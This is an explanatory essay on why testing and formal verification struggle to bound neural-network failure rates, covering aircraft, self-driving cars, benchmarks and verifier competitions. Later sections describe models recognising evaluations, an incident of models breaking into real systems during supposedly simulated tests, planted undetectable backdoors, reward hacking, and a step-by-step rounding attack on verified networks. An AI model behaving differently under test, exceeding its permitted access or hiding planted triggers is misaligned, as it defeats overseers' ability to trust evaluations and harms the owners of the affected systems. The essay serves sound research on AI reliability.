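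A long run of passed tests is still useful, because it can put an upper limit on how often a program fails. Dijkstra held that a programmer has done a decent job only if the program is flawless. Hardly anyone expects that of a neural network, so the practical question is how often it fails. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain how a fixed program can have a failure rate. Whether it answers a given input correctly does not change, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too.

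Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside the program and reason from its structure that if certain cases work, all the others must. He wrote that testing is all people can do as long as they treat a program as a black box. Nobody can read a large network's weights the way he had in mind, so developers depend on tests for any property that mathematicians can't prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a random request with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests is

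(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the failure rate were above about 3/n, the chance of n tests all passing would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

If a fault occurs once in a million requests, the chance that 100,000 tests all miss it is about 90% (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). A system that serves ten million requests a day would then fail about ten times a day because of this fault. Developers would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it before release.

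The tests also have to be independent. If a developer makes 100,000 prompts by filling different names and numbers into 100 templates, and whether the system succeeds depends mostly on the template, the run is closer to 100 tests than to 100,000, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.003%.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers ran into this limit long before neural networks were used in vehicles. The usual requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

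Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, one copy on a test bench would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

Engineers repair the bugs they find, so they could plot how the failure rate falls with each repair and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which programmers had removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but just finding the last of those bugs would require running it for about 340,000 years.

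Testing tends to find common bugs first, so the bugs that remain after each repair are rarer and harder to find, and removing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. This is a more serious worry for a network that developers retrain after each failure than for a program in which they change one line.

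Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a reasonable person should expect after a clean run. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. To justify a 50% chance of a billion more, an observer must have already seen a billion, or have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

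Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and a tester can run each one quickly, testing can take much less time than the use it simulates. They estimated 1.32 years of testing for a system that gets one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test. Developers can now also run thousands of copies of a network at once. This helps with rare requests to a chatbot or with simulated driving, as long as the simulated cases resemble the real ones and something can judge the answers as fast as the system produces them.

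### Driving 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule to self-driving cars. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. At the time, Google's cars, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves.

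The figure of 275 million miles assumes that no one dies along the way. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and having an 80% chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion. Testing for more common events would take far less driving: 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

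By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about as far as the easy case requires. Kalra and Paddock had said it would be impossible to drive such distances before putting the cars on sale. They were right, because Waymo covered most of the distance while carrying paying passengers, so most of the evidence came from using the cars rather than from testing them beforehand.

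The mileage alone doesn't answer the question about deaths, because Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes in that category than its human benchmark, or 55 fewer, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain such a gap, even though three is a small number. If the cars' true rate implied nine such crashes over that distance, they would have had three or fewer only about 2% of the time, and nine would still be 84% below the human figure.

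Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion about milder crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that their study, covering roughly 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because these crashes are common and the difference is large, it can be detected in a fraction of the miles needed to detect a difference in deaths.

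### Can other evidence shorten the test?

People judge a system by more than its test results. Developers also know how they built it, how similar systems behaved, and which parts they checked in other ways. Strigini, in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for someone whose only evidence of safety is the distance driven without an accident. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software's reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

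Bayesian statistics gives a way to combine the evidence. An assessor starts with a "prior", which states how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, and then updates it with the test results. However, few people can honestly state a complete prior, and a convenient default may be dangerously optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000", and the calculation uses the worst prior that fits it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) worked on an early version, and *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) adapted the approach to neural networks.

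A simple case shows how much the prior contributes. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system never fails at all, and has no opinion about what its failure rate would be otherwise. The system then passes n tests. The chance that it also passes the next t tests is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates p, of

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

| Future tests | No prior opinion | 90% sure of perfection |
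|---|---|---|
| As many as before | 50% | at least 97% |
| Ten times as many | 9% | at least 93% |

The improvement is large, but nearly all of it comes from the assessor's 90% prior. As the period of future operation gets longer, the guarantee falls back towards 90%, however many tests the system has passed. The method therefore relies mainly on the prior, which somebody has to justify.

Being 90% confident that a program is perfect may be defensible if the program is small and carefully reviewed, but it is hard to see what could support that confidence for a large network. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing partial beliefs on how developers built and trained the network and on mathematical checks of parts of its behaviour. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an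 observer with no prior opinion should give the next attempt an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Ten successes in a row therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short.

Tests can also provide more information than a list of passes and failures, because they can show how close a model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimated how likely a model was to give a forbidden answer to each query, rather than only recording whether it did. Researchers can calculate this from the model's token probabilities, even when the answer is far too unlikely to show up in a test.

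They found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises in a regular way as the set grows, so they could extend the trend. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the kind of trend the method fits, in which the number of zeros halves with each tenfold increase.

| Queries | Highest chance of the forbidden answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
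| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A developer who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that produces the forbidden answer a tenth of the time. For behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, Jones, Tong and colleagues made useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

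Such forecasting is useful, and it relies on a property of language models that ordinary programs lack. But it works only if near-failures precede failures. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a specific combination of events can make software fail without any gradual increase in stress beforehand. For example, the Claude Code bug that cleared the model's reasoning after an hour's idleness gave no warning in a session left idle for 59 minutes, which worked perfectly. Forecasting also requires the developer to know which behaviour to look for and to draw test queries from the same mix that users will send. It can reduce the burden for learned behaviours that go gradually from unlikely to likely, but I expect it to help little with coding errors.

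### When the conditions change

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that the system and its use stay the same. If either changes, the bound may be wrong by a large margin, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a system passes a million random tests, so that the bound on its failure rate is 3 in a million. If only 100 of those tests took place in heavy snow, the bound on its failure rate in heavy snow is 3%. If the owner then moves the system to a place where it snows heavily half the time, the bound on its overall failure rate rises to about 1.5%, which is 5,000 times the original bound. If none of the tests had taken place in heavy snow, they would set no bound on the failure rate in those conditions.

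A system's overall failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs and how often the system fails in it, so a test run without failures puts an upper bound on the rate only for the mix of conditions tested. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software. They wrote that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

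Waymo's favourable comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, because the human benchmarks leave out freeways. It is not evidence about how safe the cars are in closed freeway lanes, where California's regulators judged them an "imminent hazard" in November 2026.

The cars' software changes over time, as do the roads. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, shares Koopman's doubt about miles driven with older software (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If only the latest 10 million miles were driven with the current software, a record of no deaths in those miles would still be consistent with a rate of up to 30 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 30 times the human rate.

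Ignoring the 260 million earlier miles would waste good evidence, because a new version usually shares most of its behaviour with the old one. But nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much those miles should count for the new version. The August 2025 update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses shows that earlier miles can be weak evidence about one behaviour while remaining strong evidence about driving in general. Zhao and colleagues list changes in use as a major open problem for every safety argument that relies on a record of past operation, including theirs.

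### Does it help to exercise every neuron?

Random tests can miss whole classes of cases, so a tester might try to test each class at least once. Testers of ordinary software have a standard way to check this, called coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run, so a low score is a useful warning, but a high score doesn't prove that the lines are correct.

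Aviation uses a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a program that takes some action if

(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4

Two tests are enough to make each of the three conditions, and the decision as a whole, true once and false once. The stricter measure requires four tests, because they must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

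These measures reveal almost nothing about a neural network. The code that runs a network multiplies, adds and applies the same rule for every input, so processing a single photograph of an apple can run nearly every line. Photographs of a sound apple and a bruised one differ in the numbers the code processes, which line coverage doesn't measure.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test has activated above a chosen threshold. The idea is that an unused neuron, like a line of code that no test runs, may hold behaviour that nobody has examined. DeepXplore's program searched for inputs that activated new neurons and also made several similar networks give different outputs. These differences served as the test oracle, since at least one of the networks had to be wrong. The search found thousands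 of such inputs.

Neuron coverage is easy to satisfy. The toy network that Sun and colleagues use, taken from Huang and colleagues' survey, has six neurons after its inputs. The input (0, 1) activates four of them, and the input (0, −1) activates the other two. Two tests therefore activate all six neurons and reach 100% neuron coverage, but they don't test the network well. Sun and colleagues note that a few inputs from the training data can also reach full coverage in larger networks.

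What a network computes depends on which neurons are active together and how strongly. Six neurons have 64 possible combinations of on and off, and for 1,000 neurons the number of combinations has 302 digits. Sun and colleagues proposed measures closer to the aviation standard, which require pairs of inputs where a change in one neuron, or group of neurons, switches another in the next layer. These measures are harder to satisfy, and the resulting tests found adversarial examples. But covering every pair of connected neurons still leaves nearly all of the combinations untested.

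Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether raising neuron coverage makes tests better, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified methods for creating adversarial examples to produce tests that activate more neurons, then compared tests with higher and lower coverage. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects. Their images also looked less natural, and the networks' answers to them clustered on particular classes.

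A test written for an unused line of code exercises something the program might do, but an image made to activate an unused neuron may look like nothing a camera would ever record. The apple sorter's developers could also have activated every neuron with photographs taken under yellow evening light without learning how the network behaves under white lamps. Coverage is still worth measuring for the conventional code around a network, which contains most of the software's lines.

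### Tests have bugs too

The test oracle is usually another program, called a grader, and its mistakes affect the result. If the grader detects only half of the failures, a run of n tests with no detected failures puts an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. If the grader can't detect some type of failure, the run puts no bound on the rate of that type.

Graders can also reject correct answers. Suppose a system gets 1 answer in 1,000 wrong, and the grader rejects 1% of correct answers. The tests then produce about ten false failures for every real one, and the developers have to sort them by hand.

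SWE-bench Verified was once the best-known test of AI programming. It gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's solution. People had already screened its 500 problems, hence the name "Verified". According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems during training.

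Those two faults shift the score in opposite directions, so they can partly cancel out and leave a score that looks reasonable. Together they can also favour memorisation. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that memorised the original solution will pass, while a model that solved the problem afresh may fail. Among the highest-scoring models, a higher score can therefore reflect more memorisation.

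A defective test can also do harm directly. In 2026, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in which its models were supposed to work inside a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that a misconfiguration connected some of these tests to the internet, and that in four incidents the models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that the systems were simulated, and they gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, so the misconfiguration wasn't the only fault, but without it the behaviour would have stayed inside the test.

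### Right once, wrong the next time

Testers usually ask a model each question once. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026), has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

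The fall from about 97% to 86% shows that some of the models' mistakes are on questions they usually answer correctly. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, asking again would change nothing, and the stricter score would also be 97%. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, five answers in a row would all be right 86% of the time. A tester who sees one correct answer therefore can't conclude that the model will reliably answer even that question correctly.

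Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do and miss its failures on easy ones. Their figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers started from questions that had caused trouble. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text would probably see fewer of these failures. Still, such failures matter for an agent that must read a hundred simple charts in a row.

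### When the model can tell it is a test

Statistical bounds assume that a system responds to a case the same way in testing and in use. That assumption is usually safe for conventional software. But language models learn from text that includes many examples of tests, and test questions often have a recognisable style, with tidy scenarios, invented company names and unusually easy opportunities to misbehave, so a model may respond differently to a test case than it would to the same case in use.

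In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Newer models may well have passed that. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model recognised evaluations, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

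A model that detects a test may behave differently than it does in real use. If so, the tests contain no examples of its behaviour in use, and even a million tests without a failure would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for requests that look like tests. More tests in the same style would not help, but tests built from real requests might, because they remove the difference between tests and use that the model could respond to.

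In the cybersecurity incidents, the models made the opposite mistake: they mistook a real system for part of a test and acted accordingly. For test results to carry over to real use, a model must behave the same way whether it takes the situation to be a test or real.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A deliberately hidden flaw can be far more likely to escape testing than an accidental one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest supplier can train a network with a hidden flaw that no practical test will find.

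The simpler of their two main constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The supplier takes an honestly trained network and adds a part that checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the network gives the answer the supplier chose; otherwise, it gives its normal answer. The supplier can add a signature to almost any input by altering it very slightly. A bank that bought such a network to assess loans could test it for years without discovering this behavior, while the supplier sold approvals to applicants.

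A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the unaltered one. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist and that the tester has realistic computing power. Cryptographers believe the first assumption but have not proved it. The result covers only testers who see just the network's inputs and outputs. An expert who examined the network itself might notice the part that checks signatures.

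The other construction withstands even that inspection, but it relies on stronger assumptions. It applies to certain simple learning methods that begin by drawing random numbers. The supplier draws them from a secretly rigged distribution and then trains the network in the usual way. Even an inspector with all the weights and training data could not distinguish the rigged numbers from properly drawn ones without solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for the large networks now in use, which developers train differently.

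Dijkstra's advice to look inside the program therefore has a limit too, at least when the person who built it is an adversary. But the theorem has little bearing on accidental bugs. A programmer who mixes up two colour channels has no secret key, and no hard mathematical problem hides the mistake. If a valid signature is as hard to hit by chance as a 128-bit number, a random input triggers the planted flaw about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. An accidental flaw that rare would never trouble anybody. The planted flaw is dangerous only because its owner can trigger it at will, even though random tests will almost never reveal it. An accidental fault that causes ten failures a day in ten million random requests will cause about one failure in every million random tests, and a developer who can run enough tests will probably see it.

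## Can mathematical proof do what testing cannot?

A tester can try only some of a network's inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them at once. For example, a line of algebra shows that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Formal verification applies the same idea to software. For a neural network, a program called a verifier takes the weights, a set of inputs and a safe range for the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output in that range.

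### Bounding two neurons

Take a network that has one input x, between 0 and 1, and adds the values of two ReLU neurons:

y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

Suppose y must never exceed 0.8. The simplest method calculates the smallest and largest values each neuron can take. Since x lies between 0 and 1, x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first neuron's value lies between 0 and 0.5. The same is true of the second neuron, so y is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.8. Both neurons would have to reach 0.5 together for y to equal 1, which can't happen because the first needs x = 1 and the second needs x = 0.

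The verifier can get an exact answer by splitting the problem at x = 0.5. Below that point the first neuron is off, so y = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. Above it the second neuron is off, so y = x − 0.5, which is also at most 0.5. The true maximum is therefore 0.5, so the limit of 0.8 holds for every x. If the limit were 0.4, the same calculation would produce the counterexample x = 0, where y = 0.5.

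A verifier can remove the slack with less computation by carrying formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron's value is at most the straight line 0.5x, and the second's is at most 0.5(1 − x). The two lines add up to 0.5, so the verifier gets the right bound without splitting. The best current tools work this way and split only when the lines leave too much slack.

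### Why exact proof can be so expensive

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and an exact proof may have to consider every one. For 300 neurons, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

A good verifier skips most of them, but probably no method can do so for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but a method that was fast in every case would also solve many other hard problems quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

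Proving that a network behaves correctly is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) is 0 when both are 0, and 1 otherwise, so a single neuron can represent "a or b". A network can combine many such conditions, and proving that its output never reaches some value can then mean proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that quickly found counterexamples in every network could also be used to forge the digital signatures that some planted flaws rely on, which is another reason to doubt that such a verifier exists.

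A verifier can still succeed on useful networks even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues tried their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes together and were a possible replacement for a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

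Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks it checked ever advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. For 41 of 45 networks, it also proved a property of the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those proofs took about 110 hours in total and needed 1.5 million case splits, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks.

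Reluplex also found a real defect in one network, which was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn in a certain range of situations. Reluplex produced an input in that range for which the network advised something else. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

### What verifiers can handle now

Progress since then has been fast. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers each settled all 186 test cases built from the ACAS Xu networks, either proving the property or finding a valid counterexample within the limit of 116 seconds per case.

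The competition is also growing, from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven in 2026. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 cases, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

| Network | Weights | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
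| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Advice meets stated rules in a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings nearly satisfy physical limits | 68 of 69 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |
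| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives small changes to the image | 123 of 200 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every case for VGG-16, the largest network, but only 62% for transformers with about 1/2,000 as many weights, partly because the transformer task's designers had removed the easy cases. The computation needed also depends on how many neurons can switch on or off within the input set, and some of the VGG-16 cases allow only one pixel to change. Even VGG-16 is small by current standards, since BLOOM, a language model from 2022, has about 1,300 times as many weights.

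A proof about an image classifier usually covers only one photograph and small changes to it. A proof that the apple sorter's label for one bruised apple survives small changes doesn't apply to the next apple. Researchers therefore measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove the label stable. Certified accuracy is still a statistic from a sample, so it has the same limits as any other test result.

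Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One of the competition's networks was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, using a method that makes such proofs possible. It labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% of test images the label provably stays correct when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary training can reach about 95% accuracy, but without any guarantee.

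### When verifiers disagree

Verifiers are programs, so they have bugs too. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The competition therefore gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

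Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. Agate received 955, which its developer attributed to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers together with missing counterexamples, so these totals don't show how many penalties were for false proofs.

Some tasks are designed to catch false proofs. In one of them, SoundnessBench, the α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples so that the usual search methods would miss them. The team's own tool received its only penalty on this task.

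False proofs are hard to detect on other tasks. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for the next best tool. The designers had removed the cases in which an attack found a counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" every time might have received the same score. ACT may be better at transformers, but its ten penalties on other tasks are a reason to wait for an independent check.

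Two researchers built Vibecheck, the second-place tool, with Claude Code, which wrote it over two months. It settled 92% of the main-track cases without a penalty. That result is impressive, but it comes from testing and doesn't prove the verifier correct. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output a proof with every claim that a property holds. A much simpler program could then check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the verifier.

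### Nobody can write "harmless" as a formula

A verifier needs a specification, and the competition's properties are ones that people know how to write down. The usual one for images is

label(x′) = label(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where x is a photograph, x′ is an altered copy and ε is the largest change allowed. Nothing in the formula requires the label to be right. A network that calls every apple sound satisfies it for every photograph and every ε.

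Writing the specification was hard even for the collision-avoidance networks. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the formula. The proof attempt was still useful because it exposed the difference between what people had written and what they wanted.

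Networks that process language are harder to verify. The competition's safeNLP task includes a small network that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The task represents a sentence and each of its paraphrases as points, each given by a list of 30 numbers, and takes the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Across this network and a similar one for medical questions, the best tools proved 418 cases and refuted 662.

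It is hard to know what either number means for users, because a counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no actual sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. This was also a simple yes-or-no question. By contrast, whether an answer about chemistry is harmless depends on who asked and what they do next, and neither appears in the network's output.

A developer could train a second network to score harmfulness and then prove that the first network's outputs always score low. But the proof would not rule out harmful outputs that the second network mistakenly scored low. Similarly, GPT-2 learned to produce outputs that earned a high reward, whether or not the reward was correct.

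### What a proof assumes about the world

A proof covers only its stated inputs and conditions. For ACAS Xu, the proofs concern the numbers that reach the network. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network will give advice for that distance rather than the real one. The proofs also don't establish that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Katz and colleagues left that for future work, which would require a model of how aircraft move.

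The lamps in the packing hall pose the same problem. A proof that allows each pixel value to change by 1/255 doesn't cover new lamps that change many of them by far more. The developers could describe the effect of different lamps mathematically and include it in the proof, but only if they anticipate the change. One competition task takes a similar approach to slanted handwritten digits, using a second network to generate the slanted versions while the verifier checks whether the classifier reads all of them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 cases, but their proofs apply only to the distortions that the second network can generate.

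### How rounding breaks a certificate

The third gap is between the network in the proof and the program that runs. Most verifiers model exact arithmetic, but chips round. Suppose a network computes one score as (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, the sum from the earlier rounding example. The exact result is 0.1, but the program gets 0. If the other score is 0.05, a proof that the first score is always higher would be valid in exact arithmetic, but the program would still choose the second.

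Ordinary trained networks can fail in this way without such extreme numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that classify digits and small photographs. A network's margin is the score of the right class minus the highest other score, and a verifier certifies an image if the margin stays above zero for every permitted change. The attack has three steps:

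1. Darken an image until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find a permitted change that brings the margin almost to zero.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that image, keeping those that lower the computed margin, until rounding errors push it below zero.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that contradicted the certificate. Every method failed at least eight times, and the worst, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed on 32 images.

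Someone who designs the network can do more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks in which rounding errors make a verifier give a wrong result. A verifier can protect its own arithmetic by always rounding its bounds outwards, but the deployed chip may still add numbers in a different order. An attacker can use the resulting difference as a hidden switch, so that the network behaves well on one machine and swaps its answers on another. A verifier that correctly analyses the full-precision network will miss the switch.

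These attacks rely on carefully chosen images or networks. For an ordinary photograph with a margin of 2, a rounding error of a millionth makes no difference. I would therefore worry about rounding mainly when someone has a motive to cheat or the chips use coarse formats such as BF16.

Jia and Rinard warn that adding a safety margin, for example by checking changes of up to 0.1 and claiming safety only up to 0.09999, gives no guarantee, because an adversary can design a network that magnifies the errors. They suggest that a verifier's developers should state which implementations its proofs cover. Another option is to restrict a network's values to multiples of a fixed step. If the errors are always smaller than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple removes them.

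Rounding is only one part of this gap. When the apple sorter's camera software swapped red and blue, any proof about the network's weights would have remained valid, but red apples would have appeared blue in the images the network received.

### Does undecidability rule out proof?

Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes cite the theorem to argue that verifying AI is impossible in principle, but it does not rule out verifying programs whose running time and memory are bounded.

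One pass through a fixed network stops after a known number of steps. On a real computer, the network also has a finite number of possible inputs, so a verifier could in principle run it on each of them. The problem is therefore decidable, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

The theorem can apply to an idealised agent. If a network runs in a loop and can read and write unlimited notes, it may be able to imitate any computer program, and then no general method can decide whether such an agent will ever take a certain action. A real agent has limited memory, which makes the question decidable, but this helps little in practice because the number of possible states of one gigabyte of memory has about 2.4 billion digits.

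Even for idealised programs, the theorem rules out only a method that works on all of them. Programmers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with a proof in mind. The more practical question is whether developers can build useful AI systems that allow such proofs.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Each has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than a proof that none can happen. The world model can leave things out, but it should cover all future effects that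 matter for the specification, and its simplifications should be conservative.

This makes the assumptions explicit, which is a real advantage over a long list of passed tests. But it doesn't make them true. The overall risk satisfies

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail)

If a proof limits the first term to one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the world model omits something important, the total bound is still about one in a thousand. A better proof can't reduce the chance of an omission.

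The critics focus on that term. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where much of what RNA does is unknown, and estimates that one type of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

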